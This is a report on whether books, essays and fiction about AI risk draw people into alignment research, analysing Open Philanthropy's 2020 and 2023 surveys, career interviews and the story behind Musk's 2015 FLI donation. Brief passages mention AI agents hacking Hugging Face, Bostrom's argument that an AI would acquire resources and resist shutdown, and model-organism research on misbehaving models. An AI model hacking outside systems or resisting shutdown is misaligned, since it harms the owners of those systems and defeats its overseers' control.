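# Public Communication About AI Risk and Entry into Alignment Research

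## The question and what is needed to answer it

Public communication about AI risk consists of the books, essays, fiction, videos and news reports that present people outside the field with the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic and perhaps irreversible harm. Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. In a familiar story, a teenager or student comes across a book, takes the argument seriously, and some years later works on the problem for a living. Many researchers tell this story about themselves, but nobody knows how many of them would have the same job without the book.

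*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes nine such career histories. Asya Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14. Ryan Kidd, who directs the training fellowship MATS, read it in high school. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organisation Apollo, was in his first week of university in 2015 when someone handed him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

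Other details make it less clear how much the books mattered. Years after the novel, Nanda still expected to go into finance, and he came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. By then he had also been to a summer programme, joined a student group and had a call with a careers adviser. Kidd did not expect human-level AI soon until about 2020, and he ranks the novel fourth among his influences. When Bergal asked Hobbhahn what had mattered most, he talked about people he looked up to, grants and MATS, and did not mention the book. A book appears in five of the nine histories, but only Nanda and Kidd name one when they list what influenced them. Bergal chose the nine herself and calls them cherry-picked, so the proportions mean little. Still, the same life can support two readings. The book may have led the reader towards alignment research, or a 14-year-old who enjoys a very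 long novel about scientific reasoning may already have been heading there.

### The works, and the field they are supposed to feed

Five works come up repeatedly. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010 to 2015), or HPMOR, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling of the Harry Potter story with a hero who applies the scientific method to magic. *Superintelligence* (2014) is the Oxford philosopher Bostrom's academic argument that machines far smarter than people could escape human control. Tim Urban's long essay on the website Wait But Why (2015) presents much of that argument with jokes and stick figures. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, narrates how a race to build superhuman AI might unfold. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the bluntest version of the argument and is written for a general audience.

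Two communities passed these works around. The rationality community consists of the readers and writers around LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and many people have entered AI safety through it. Bergal's impression is that before 2023 far more people arrived through EA, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. News coverage may partly explain the change. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts how the debate soon drew in the heads of the AI companies.

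The AI safety field includes alignment research as well as policy, evaluation and support work aimed at preventing severe harm from AI. The field is small, with over a thousand people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, gives a clear example by quoting Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. By contrast, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes work on "model organisms", in which researchers set up toy environments where a real model misbehaves so that they can study the misbehaviour and see which remedies help.

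Far more people do the first kind of work. Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles and other public information, and three of the four companies said the figure was too low but didn't provide another. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be about a tenth of the staff. So a reader inspired by a book to "work on AI" enters a job market where most openings are for the first kind of work.

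The border between the two kinds of work is also not sharp. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction and discussed the possible harmful side effects of each. They wrote that the document would have been very empty if they had included only directions without such side effects. In their view, a safety technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. A count of new alignment researchers therefore does not yet measure added safety, and people in the field disagree about how much more research is needed. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he expects present methods to suffice and saw no point in further speculative alignment work. Yudkowsky still fears that there will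 be too little time to learn from mistakes.

### From reader to researcher

Entering the field takes five steps: encountering the argument about AI risk, believing it, deciding to act, getting trained and getting a job. People sometimes repeat steps or take them out of order, but the division is useful because a book can have a large effect on the early steps and almost none on the last ones.

Communication most clearly affects whether people encounter the argument. 80,000 Hours counts *AI 2027* and the video channel AI in Context among projects that often introduce people to the topic. This report calls that introduction a person's first exposure. Even at this stage, a book may need someone to pass it on. Hobbhahn got his copy from another person, and so did Gabriel Wu, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who was given Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on threats to human survival, when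 he started at Harvard.

A reader can accept one part of the case for AI risk without the others. Adam Kaufman of the research organisation Redwood told Bergal that he had known from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but had assumed it would not come in his lifetime. He changed his mind at university, in a student group, while language models kept improving. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, already believed in high school that human-level AI was coming and that it mattered to get it right, but he did not know that people were working on it. A book can supply each of these beliefs, though the technology's progress also helped persuade Kaufman.

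When readers decide whether to act, other things besides the book begin to influence them. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports from a picnic about AI risk, where one guest, Matthew Khoriaty, had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. He gave the danger as his reason, but he also had a fellowship to take. Hobbhahn says that his early grants removed his excuses, because he no longer had to ask whether the work was financially responsible. Bergal speculates, generalising from anecdotes, that programmes and events often make people treat a career change as a real possibility when they had previously engaged with the ideas online and in the abstract. Her view calls for some caution because her team funds programmes and events, although it also funds content.

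A book can't provide a mentor, a salary or a vacancy, so at the training and hiring steps it can only have influence through other people, such as a donor who funds places, an employer who opens a safety team, a friend who urges an application, or a politician who votes for a new institute. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to organisations that train and connect newcomers. Zvi reports that Representative Greg Casar came to take extinction risk seriously as a direct result of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments do create posts once they are worried, and 80,000 Hours cites the UK's AI Security Institute as one result of official attention to AI safety. If a book persuades a donor to pay for fifty fellowships, the fellows may never have read it and so would not name it in a survey.

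### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a book, article or programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A book has no counterfactual effect on whether a reader enters alignment research if that reader would have entered anyway.

An influence may change when someone enters the field rather than whether they do. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that the people around her at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, her colleague there when Bergal wrote, thought he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but much more slowly. Six months of extra work is valuable but is a small fraction of a career, and a survey that asks only "did this influence you?" will record a yes without measuring the size of the effect.

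The estimate for BlueDot Impact in the 80,000 Hours guide shows how much depends on the counterfactual. BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI safety and has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time roles in the field. If the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption rather than a count, and at 1% the credit falls to about ten careers. The figure of nearly 1,000 also needs checking, because the same guide gives a total of just over a thousand people in the whole field in 2025. Either almost everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course, or the field has grown very quickly since, or the two counts define the field differently.

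Replaceability is the extent to which someone equally good would have filled a post had this person not entered the field. If everyone in alignment research were fully replaceable, a book could bring in a hundred excellent people and leave the amount of research unchanged, because they would displace others just as good. 80,000 Hours argues that this mostly does not happen. Some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer wants, and the best candidate is often significantly better than the next. That is plausible for senior posts but less obvious for beginners, who will face many competitors. The 80,000 Hours guide also cites an estimate from two training organisations that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. Founders differ because they create posts for others. Hobbhahn is sure that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and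 it is hard to name who would have started it in his place.

Survivorship bias comes from studying only people who entered and stayed, and leaving out those who were unmoved or put off. If you asked people in a gym in December whether their New Year's resolution had worked, nearly all of them would say yes. Nearly all the evidence on entry into AI safety has this bias, and the better sources include this caveat. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose describes the results of Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of about 200 people as "primarily data about success stories". The survey was by invitation, and the invitations went mostly to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already thought promising, so it missed anyone whom the ideas had wholly repelled.

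Critch and Krueger wrote that media reports leaning on science-fiction images of AI had deterred some academics from the subject. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who stay away are hard to survey. It may be right, but this is a guess about a group that nobody has asked. A survey of people already in the field would give the same result for a book that attracted ten researchers and put off twenty as for one that attracted ten and put off none.

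### Opinion, applicants and researchers

Much of the disagreement about whether communication works comes from treating three questions as one: whether it changes opinion, whether it brings applicants, and whether it adds working researchers.

Public opinion can change a lot without anyone changing jobs. Zvi quotes figures from the pollster David Shor in the autumn of 2026 showing that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that voters ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Those who do act may choose something other than research. At the picnic, Marketplace also met Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, and Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher at a software company who was questioning her plans for a PhD. If urgency leads someone like her to skip the training, the field could even lose a researcher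 because of communication. O'Callahan left capabilities work when he resigned but, judging by his statement, did not move into alignment.

Applications are a step closer to measuring entry, but they can still mislead. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of a policy fellowship at the think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications, while IAPS heard from only a few qualified people when it was looking for someone to help run the fellowship. A surge of applications after a bestseller or a scandal shows that people want to enter, but whether the field benefits depends on who they are, how many places there are, and whom they displace.

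The number of working researchers matters most here, and it is the hardest outcome to connect to any book because so few readers become researchers. If a book with a million readers brought fifty people into the field who would otherwise have stayed out, that would be a very large contribution to a field of a thousand. But those fifty would be only one reader in 20,000, and a random survey of 2,000 readers would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

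## What people in the field say brought them in

Because so few readers become researchers, it is easier to start with people already in the field and ask how they got there. Open Philanthropy did this in surveys in 2020 and 2023. The surveys are unusually detailed, but Open Philanthropy is a funder and was also using them to find out whether its own grants had worked.

### The 217 people in the 2020 survey

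Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey, and 217 responded. That rate of about 90% is very high for a questionnaire that took about three hours, even with $200 offered to each respondent or a charity of their choice. Because so few people declined, any large bias in the sample must come from who was invited.

The funder asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields to recommend people who were doing, or interested in, what it called longtermist priority work. (Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously.) In practice this meant work on risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and enlarging EA and the communities around it. The 217 respondents therefore include many people besides alignment researchers, and a good many had not yet settled on one of these areas.

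Candidates also had to look exceptionally promising. One suggested test was whether the adviser would rather their second-favourite organisation lose a one-off donation of $150,000 than have the candidate barred from the field. The advisers' opinion of the candidate also had to have risen since mid-2017. Finally, candidates had to know EA well enough, or be close enough to someone in it, that a long personal questionnaire from Open Philanthropy would not seem strange.

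Under that last condition, a computer scientist who read *Superintelligence*, changed research topic and never attended an EA event would probably not have been invited. Yet this is the clearest case of a book bringing someone into the field on its own. Some of the advisers also worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about, and the people they knew best are likely to have thought well of those organisations. Both features bias the results towards organisations and away from books.

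Open Philanthropy then gave every respondent a weight, its best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Someone with a weight of 50 counted for as much as two people with 25. Open Philanthropy kept the weights private and stressed how uncertain they were. Weighting changed OpenAI's result a lot, because its employees tended to get high weights and to credit their employer. It made little difference to the results for written works, although they looked slightly less important in one of the weighted breakdowns.

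### From answers to scores

Open Philanthropy began its questionnaire with an open question, asking respondents to think back to their teenage years and list whatever had increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability and background. Respondents then picked the four most important items. This differs somewhat from asking what brought them into the field, because a good employer can raise someone's impact without having influenced their choice of work. OpenAI, for example, scored high because it employed some of the respondents.

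The 217 respondents listed 867 influences they considered most important, ranging from "Medical school" to "Generally altruistic mindset". Only about 38% of these were either a specific person or an organisation, work or meeting place on Open Philanthropy's own list. Another 11% or so were general references to EA and related communities, such as "conversations with EAs". Roughly half had no clear connection with EA, the rationality community or AI risk. That half includes supportive families and open-minded temperaments, which publications cannot provide.

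The survey then asked about 34 named influences, including organisations, authors' works, forums and local groups. Respondents rated each one on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", and could use each of the two extreme answers only three times. Open Philanthropy converted the answers into "impact points", giving 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with the equivalent negative values for hindrance. When a respondent ticked more than one answer, Open Philanthropy averaged the points, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together gave (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. Each influence's percentage share was its points from all respondents divided by the total for all influences. For the weighted version, it first multiplied each person's points by that person's weight.

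The choice of 1, 3 and 10 affects the ranking. Suppose a novel helped five people a lot and a website helped fifteen people an ordinary amount. The novel gets 50 points and the website 45, but on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the novel would get 15 and the website 30. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that others might prefer a different scale, and it used three further measures: how often an influence appeared among the four top factors, how often respondents mentioned it anywhere in their open answers, and how often they picked it when asked for the best three of the 34. It recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

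Rose reports that, across the measures, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. These shares cover only the 34 listed influences. Including conversations and other direct dealings with individuals changes the split to roughly 40% for organisations, 30% individuals, 15% content and 10% groups. This second split rests on a single measure, the four top factors.

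The 15% applies only to the 38% of listings that Open Philanthropy could assign to a person or a listed influence, so written works account for about 6% of all listings, or around 50 out of 867. If nobody listed two works, fewer than a quarter of respondents put one among their top four factors. The true number could be somewhat higher, because a book that was not on the list of 34 would have been left uncategorised.

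Within this modest total, three authors did about as well as whole organisations. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were among the seven influences that scored highly on every measure Open Philanthropy used. The other four were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. Adjusting the scores for cost, which Open Philanthropy did not do, would presumably favour the authors. Singer, however, is known for writing about poverty and animals, so some of the credit for written work has nothing to do with communication about AI.

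Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than a hundred times as much as the others. But the highest-scoring of the 34 efforts got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. The funder listed these 34 because it already knew they were prominent, so the results don't show that a typical book or blog on AI risk has a decent effect. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that most people who produce content should expect little reach.

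Asking in different ways also gave an unplanned test of how reliable the answers are. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents worked through the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered in their own words. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, because the survey was not anonymous to the funder and respondents may also have been crediting it for funding other items on the list. Local groups ranked first or joint first in the open answers, but fourth or seventh in the prompted ones.

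A closer look at 50 respondents found that about 20% gave inconsistent answers. They named one organisation, work or platform among their top factors, then preferred a different one, which they had not named, when asked to choose from the list. Someone whose answer changes within a single questionnaire is unlikely to remember precisely how a book influenced them five years earlier. The survey report also raises the possibility that people generally overrate particular events in their life stories, in which case the small effects would be mostly noise and only the largest would deserve attention.

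Respondents rarely said that anything had hindered them. Negative answers made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences, although sources linked to the rationality community drew more complaints than others. Because the survey missed people who had been put off by the ideas, this is weak evidence that the works do little harm.

### First contact

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how they first learned about EA or related ideas, which included rationality, Bostrom's writing on threats to human survival and occasionally futurism. A respondent's first exposure may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy sorted the written answers by hand and gave each person up to three labels, but used only one in about 85% of cases.

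The most common label was personal contact, such as a friend, partner or relative, which applied to about a quarter of respondents. On a looser definition, 79 of the 217 (36%) had some help from someone they knew. The introductions came from dozens of different friends and relatives, and no single introducer came up more than twice.

The gap between a quarter and 36% comes from a decision about how to credit books. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR and the reader loved it, finished it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited HPMOR, reasoning that anybody could have recommended it but no other book could have taken its place. It conceded that this distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent". The distinction is debatable. A well-connected student might have heard about HPMOR from another friend, but the same friend might also have recommended something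 else that worked just as well. The decision affects roughly 20 people, a tenth of the sample, and there is no neutral way to classify them.

Surprisingly many respondents credited Urban's blog, Wait But Why, with introducing them: half as many as credited Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Some had come through his essay on superintelligence, others through a post about careers that links to 80,000 Hours. Only a few considered the blog important to their later impact, which may be partly because it was not among the 34 listed influences, so nobody was prompted to rate it.

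Bostrom's work, by contrast, was among the most important influences overall, even though fewer people first met the ideas through it than through a class at school or university, which accounted for about 4% of respondents. *Superintelligence* seems to have mainly influenced people who had already come across the surrounding ideas elsewhere. Urban's essay, which drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, may have introduced a few of them to those ideas.

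Half the respondents had encountered the ideas by the age of 20, and 27% by 18. Rose reports that, on average, they thought 16 would have been the best age for them personally. This is an argument for reaching teenagers, but it comes from people who are glad they were reached. The survey did not include people who encountered the same ideas as teenagers and went into other careers.

The median year of first exposure was 2015, when *Superintelligence*, HPMOR and Urban's essay were close to the height of their influence. Rose thinks that most of the effects the survey recorded happened between 2015 and 2018. The results are informative about that period but a poor guide to how the same works would affect a student today, who can hardly avoid hearing about AI.

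A broader survey, run the same year by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers a partial check. It covered the whole EA movement, was open to anyone, and had about ten times as many respondents. Open Philanthropy compared the two surveys and found similar patterns, with personal contact in first place in both. LessWrong and HPMOR had introduced a somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's hand-picked group. This could mean Yudkowsky's readers were more likely to end up in work that the funder valued, or merely that the funder's advisers belonged to the same social circles as his readers.

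Podcasts had introduced about 7% of the people in the broader survey but only 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents. Most of the difference seems to come from timing. About 60% of those who named a podcast meant Sam Harris's, and he interviewed the EA philosopher Will MacAskill in 2020. People typically came to the attention of Open Philanthropy's advisers two to four years after first hearing of the ideas, so the interview was too late for many of his listeners to have impressed the advisers by that autumn. One popular broadcaster can change how people enter the field within a year, but the change won't show up in a survey of established people for several more.

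Small differences in these lists, such as eight mentions for one work and five for another, mean very little. Four percent of respondents came through a class, but a reader of the report calculated that, allowing for chance, the share in the wider group could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey was similar, with 329 responses, and Bergal published its main table in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents again listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. This time 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. These are the leading entries, together with all the written works and forums in the table and, for comparison, MATS:

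| Influence, named without prompting | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
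| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Cold Takes (a blog) | 5 | 2% |

Thirty-seven people cited Yudkowsky's writing, about as many as cited the whole series of EA conferences and three times as many as cited Bostrom's. The table has only one row for him, so it doesn't show how many meant HPMOR and how many meant his essays on rationality or AI.

The table also does not give the number of people who named any written work. The six authors and the blog have 106 mentions between them. The share of respondents who named at least one of them would be 11% if the same 37 people made all the mentions, and 32% if nobody named more than one. The true share must lie between these, which fits the estimate of just under a quarter for 2020. The 60% for funded programmes combines many programmes, so it is not comparable with the 11% for Yudkowsky alone.

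Some of these authors write mostly about other things. MacAskill and Singer account for 31 of the 106 mentions, and both are best known for arguing that people should do more good and do it more effectively. A reader who is already looking for a way to help can encounter the argument about AI later, from someone else. So writing about AI risk brought in fewer people than writing as a whole did.

Bergal lists several reasons for caution. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. If a student group or fellowship supplies the names, its former members will be well represented and will mention it. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought funded programmes to mind. Her team tries to correct for these effects when it uses the data, but the published table contains the raw counts. The biases again seem more likely to overstate the influence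 of programmes than of books, because nobody recruits survey respondents for having read *Superintelligence*.

The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so both surveys describe a time when most people had never used a chatbot capable enough to cause concern. Such data ages quickly. MATS, for example, had six mentions in 2023, yet three of the nine people whose histories Bergal collected for the 2026 article had been through it. Her examples of recent popular content, *AI 2027*, the AI in Context videos and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all appeared after her team's last survey.

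### Interviews and would-be researchers

Interviews cover far fewer people but show how a book affected someone at a particular point in their life. Nonlinear, an organisation that supported work on AI safety, interviewed eleven people about how they came to work in the field. Three said that *Superintelligence* had been particularly important to their decision, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours. All eleven were at least somewhat familiar with EA or the rationality community.

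Alex Turner's story is about the best evidence a personal account can offer for a book's influence, because he had the skills and a settled path before he read it. He read HPMOR in 2016 and *Superintelligence* in 2017, the latter while doing a PhD in artificial intelligence on a topic unrelated to safety. Bostrom's book persuaded him that safety was a serious problem. He taught himself a good deal of mathematics, got to know researchers in the field, won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and changed both his research topic and his supervisor. Stephen Casper similarly moved from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and machine learning after reading *Superintelligence*, but he had been interested in EA since high school and belonged to a university group, so he was much closer to the field when he read it.

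Ondrej Bajgar's path was less direct. As a mathematics student he read Urban's essay, became convinced that AI would be radically important, and began to study machine learning, though not safety. He then took a job at IBM Watson. He began to worry about AI only after he attended large conferences and saw how fast the field was moving and how little attention anyone paid to the long-term effects. That worry, rather than the essay alone, led him to join a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute.

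Other kinds of writing mattered too. In high school, Dan Hendrycks read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a work of moral philosophy that inspired him to work exceptionally hard. In his first year at university an acquaintance suggested AI, and he chose it over a career in quantitative trading. Ethan Perez was looking for a useful way to apply his skills when he found 80,000 Hours, and he later moved further towards safety after reading a technical paper, *AI Safety via Debate*. Vael Gates, whose account mentions no book, came across the subject through an interest in computational models of cognition. Nonlinear notes that its interviewees are not a random sample and warns of survivorship bias, and eleven people are too few for the proportions to mean much.

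The nine people in Bergal's article give people and events a larger role. Hobbhahn got his copy of *Superintelligence* seven years before he began doing safety research on the side with a grant. Wu received *The Precipice* as a new student, but gave much of the credit to members of the Harvard group who kept nudging him to apply for things. Aric Floyd, who now presents AI in Context, left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal. He took the event's expense as a sign that the organisers really wanted him in particular to think about the problem, which a mass-market paperback couldn't have shown him. Kidd, however, put *The Precipice* second on his list, above every workshop and fellowship, because it convinced him that AI was the most pressing threat and that he should work on it now.

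The people described above all entered the field. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that tried to help newcomers, asked people interested in AI safety who were still outside the field what they lacked. AI Safety Field-Building Hub's *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that respondents from universities more often wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while those from industry more often wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* tries to address requests that include a list of resources and a chance to work with someone more experienced.

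The organiser later commented on the analysis that, judging by the timing of the replies, about half the respondents had probably come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If that is right, dozens of his viewers were interested enough to fill in a form about their careers, which is some evidence that videos get people to consider working in the field. But it also means that any question about what had influenced the respondents would have favoured Miles because so many were recruited through him, just as sending the same survey to a university group would have favoured university groups.

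The organiser also recalled that a substantial share of respondents wanted help that already existed, but could only place the figure somewhere between 20% and 70%. These people had heard the argument and wanted to act on it, but didn't know where to go. Communication that told them where to find help would be useful, though it would be more like a directory than a bestselling book.

All these sources also leave out researchers who have never heard of AI alignment. Gates went on to interview nearly 100 AI researchers, and AI Safety Field-Building Hub reports that only 39% had heard of it. The argument had never reached the rest under that name, so the books had neither persuaded them nor failed to.

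### Dividing the credit

Most of these careers had several influences, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. Suppose a student will enter alignment research only if she wins a fellowship, and will apply for one only if she has read a certain book or joined a student group. She does both and wins the fellowship. She would not have entered the field without the fellowship, so its counterfactual effect is one researcher. The book's counterfactual effect is zero, because she would still have applied after joining the group, and by the same reasoning the group's effect is also zero. But if she had done neither, she would not have applied.

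Economists divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value. They consider every order in which the three influences could reach her and, for each order, credit the one whose arrival makes her enter the field. Of the six possible orders, the fellowship is decisive in four, the book in one and the group in one, so the fellowship gets two-thirds of the credit and the other two get a sixth each. If she were asked to list her main influences, she would probably name all three, and each would get equal credit.

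Now suppose that she needed all three. Each then has a counterfactual effect of one whole researcher. The book's admirers, the group's organisers and the fellowship's funder can each correctly claim that effect, but adding their figures together would count her three times. Percentages like those in the 2020 survey avoid this double counting because they have to sum to 100, but a book with a share of 5% could have been indispensable to many people or to none.

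Nanda told Bergal that he came across LessWrong and EA through HPMOR. Later, in the Cambridge EA group, he began to think that he should perhaps do something about these ideas in his career. How much HPMOR contributed to that depends on whether he would have found the group without it, as a mathematically gifted student at Cambridge might have.

The 2020 questionnaire asked whether another event would have had a similar effect if a given factor had been absent, but none of the four measures that Open Philanthropy published uses the answers. They would be worth publishing, even as rough totals. People are not good judges of what they would otherwise have done, but an answer such as "I would have found this anyway" at least addresses whether the factor made a difference.

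Even so, in both survey years and in the interviews, a minority of people who went on to serious work in the field named a piece of writing among the main reasons, often without any prompting. Survivorship bias doesn't undermine this finding, which is only about people who entered the field, but it is a problem for anyone using the figures to estimate how a book affects its readers in general. People's memories would also have to be very inaccurate for there to be no effect at all. If four out of five of the 37 people who named Yudkowsky's writing in 2023 were mistaken, and would have ended up in the same work without it, that would still leave seven people, from one author and one sample of 329, in a field that had only about a thousand full-time workers two years later.

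## Superintelligence and the popular non-fiction that followed it

A serious popular book can add researchers by persuading readers to retrain, as Alex Turner did after reading *Superintelligence*. It can also persuade a few people who control money, jobs or academic prestige, and who then make the research possible for others. If one reader in 20,000 changes career, a book needs 400,000 readers to produce twenty researchers directly, while one rich reader can add as many by paying for twenty research positions.

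Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the natural case for testing whether a book can draw people into alignment research by reaching influential readers. Elon Musk recommended it publicly and within six months had given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. But several other things were happening at the time, some of which had begun before the book came out, so it is hard to tell how much the book contributed.

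### From the book to Musk's $10 million

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a system could be far more capable than people and still pursue something of no value to them. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it achieve that goal. He concluded that people have to work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds one. The book sold well for a dense work from an academic press, and in August it was seventeenth on the New York Times's list of science bestsellers.

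That same month, Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The press quoted the second remark for longer, and Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015) repeated it the following July alongside a similar warning from Stephen Hawking. Bill Gates also recommended the book in March 2015, after Musk had made his donation.

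The money went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit founded in early 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and others. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind among the signatories. FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January.

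Most of the main figures were already worried about AI before *Superintelligence* was published, although the timing of the donation is consistent with the book having caused it. In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In May, Hawking, Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek had published a newspaper article warning that people were not taking the risks of very advanced AI seriously enough. Tallinn's concern dated back to 2009 and came from reading Yudkowsky's essays online. A history that begins with *Superintelligence* therefore gives Bostrom some credit that belongs to Yudkowsky.

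Kumar's press release for FLI instead attributes the donation to the open letter, saying that Musk was moved by seeing so many researchers agree. Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This is good evidence of what immediately prompted the donation, but FLI and Musk both had reason to present it as a response to scientific opinion, which sounds better than a response to a book. The letter may also have prompted a gift that Musk was already inclined to make, partly because of Bostrom.

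It is even harder to tell how much the book influenced the signatories. The letter asked for AI that is "robust and beneficial", and a researcher could sign it out of concern about software errors or autonomous weapons without accepting any of the arguments in *Superintelligence*.

Most plausibly, the book strengthened a concern Musk already had and gave people about to meet in Puerto Rico a common text to argue over. That may have brought the donation forward or made it larger. But FLI, its founders' worries and Musk's interest all existed independently of the book.

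### What the grants paid for

FLI offered the first $6 million of Musk's money to researchers through an open competition, and nearly 300 applied. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains Open Philanthropy's part in the process. An Open Philanthropy programme officer read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

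On 1 July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years. Most were due to start by September. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas later looked most promising.

The average was a little under $200,000 a team, but the grants varied a lot. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, about a fifth of the total, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports $49,310 from FLI. Together with $8,700 from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, that would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. The number of projects, 37, is therefore not the number of new researchers, since some projects supported several people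 and others supported less than one full-time researcher.

Many of the projects were also outside alignment research, including one on the economic effects of AI and others on law and policy. Those closest to alignment included three on how AI systems could learn people's preferences by observing them, and one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Open Philanthropy thought early attempts to have AI systems learn human values might inform later work, and it listed projects led by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano among the winners that tried this.

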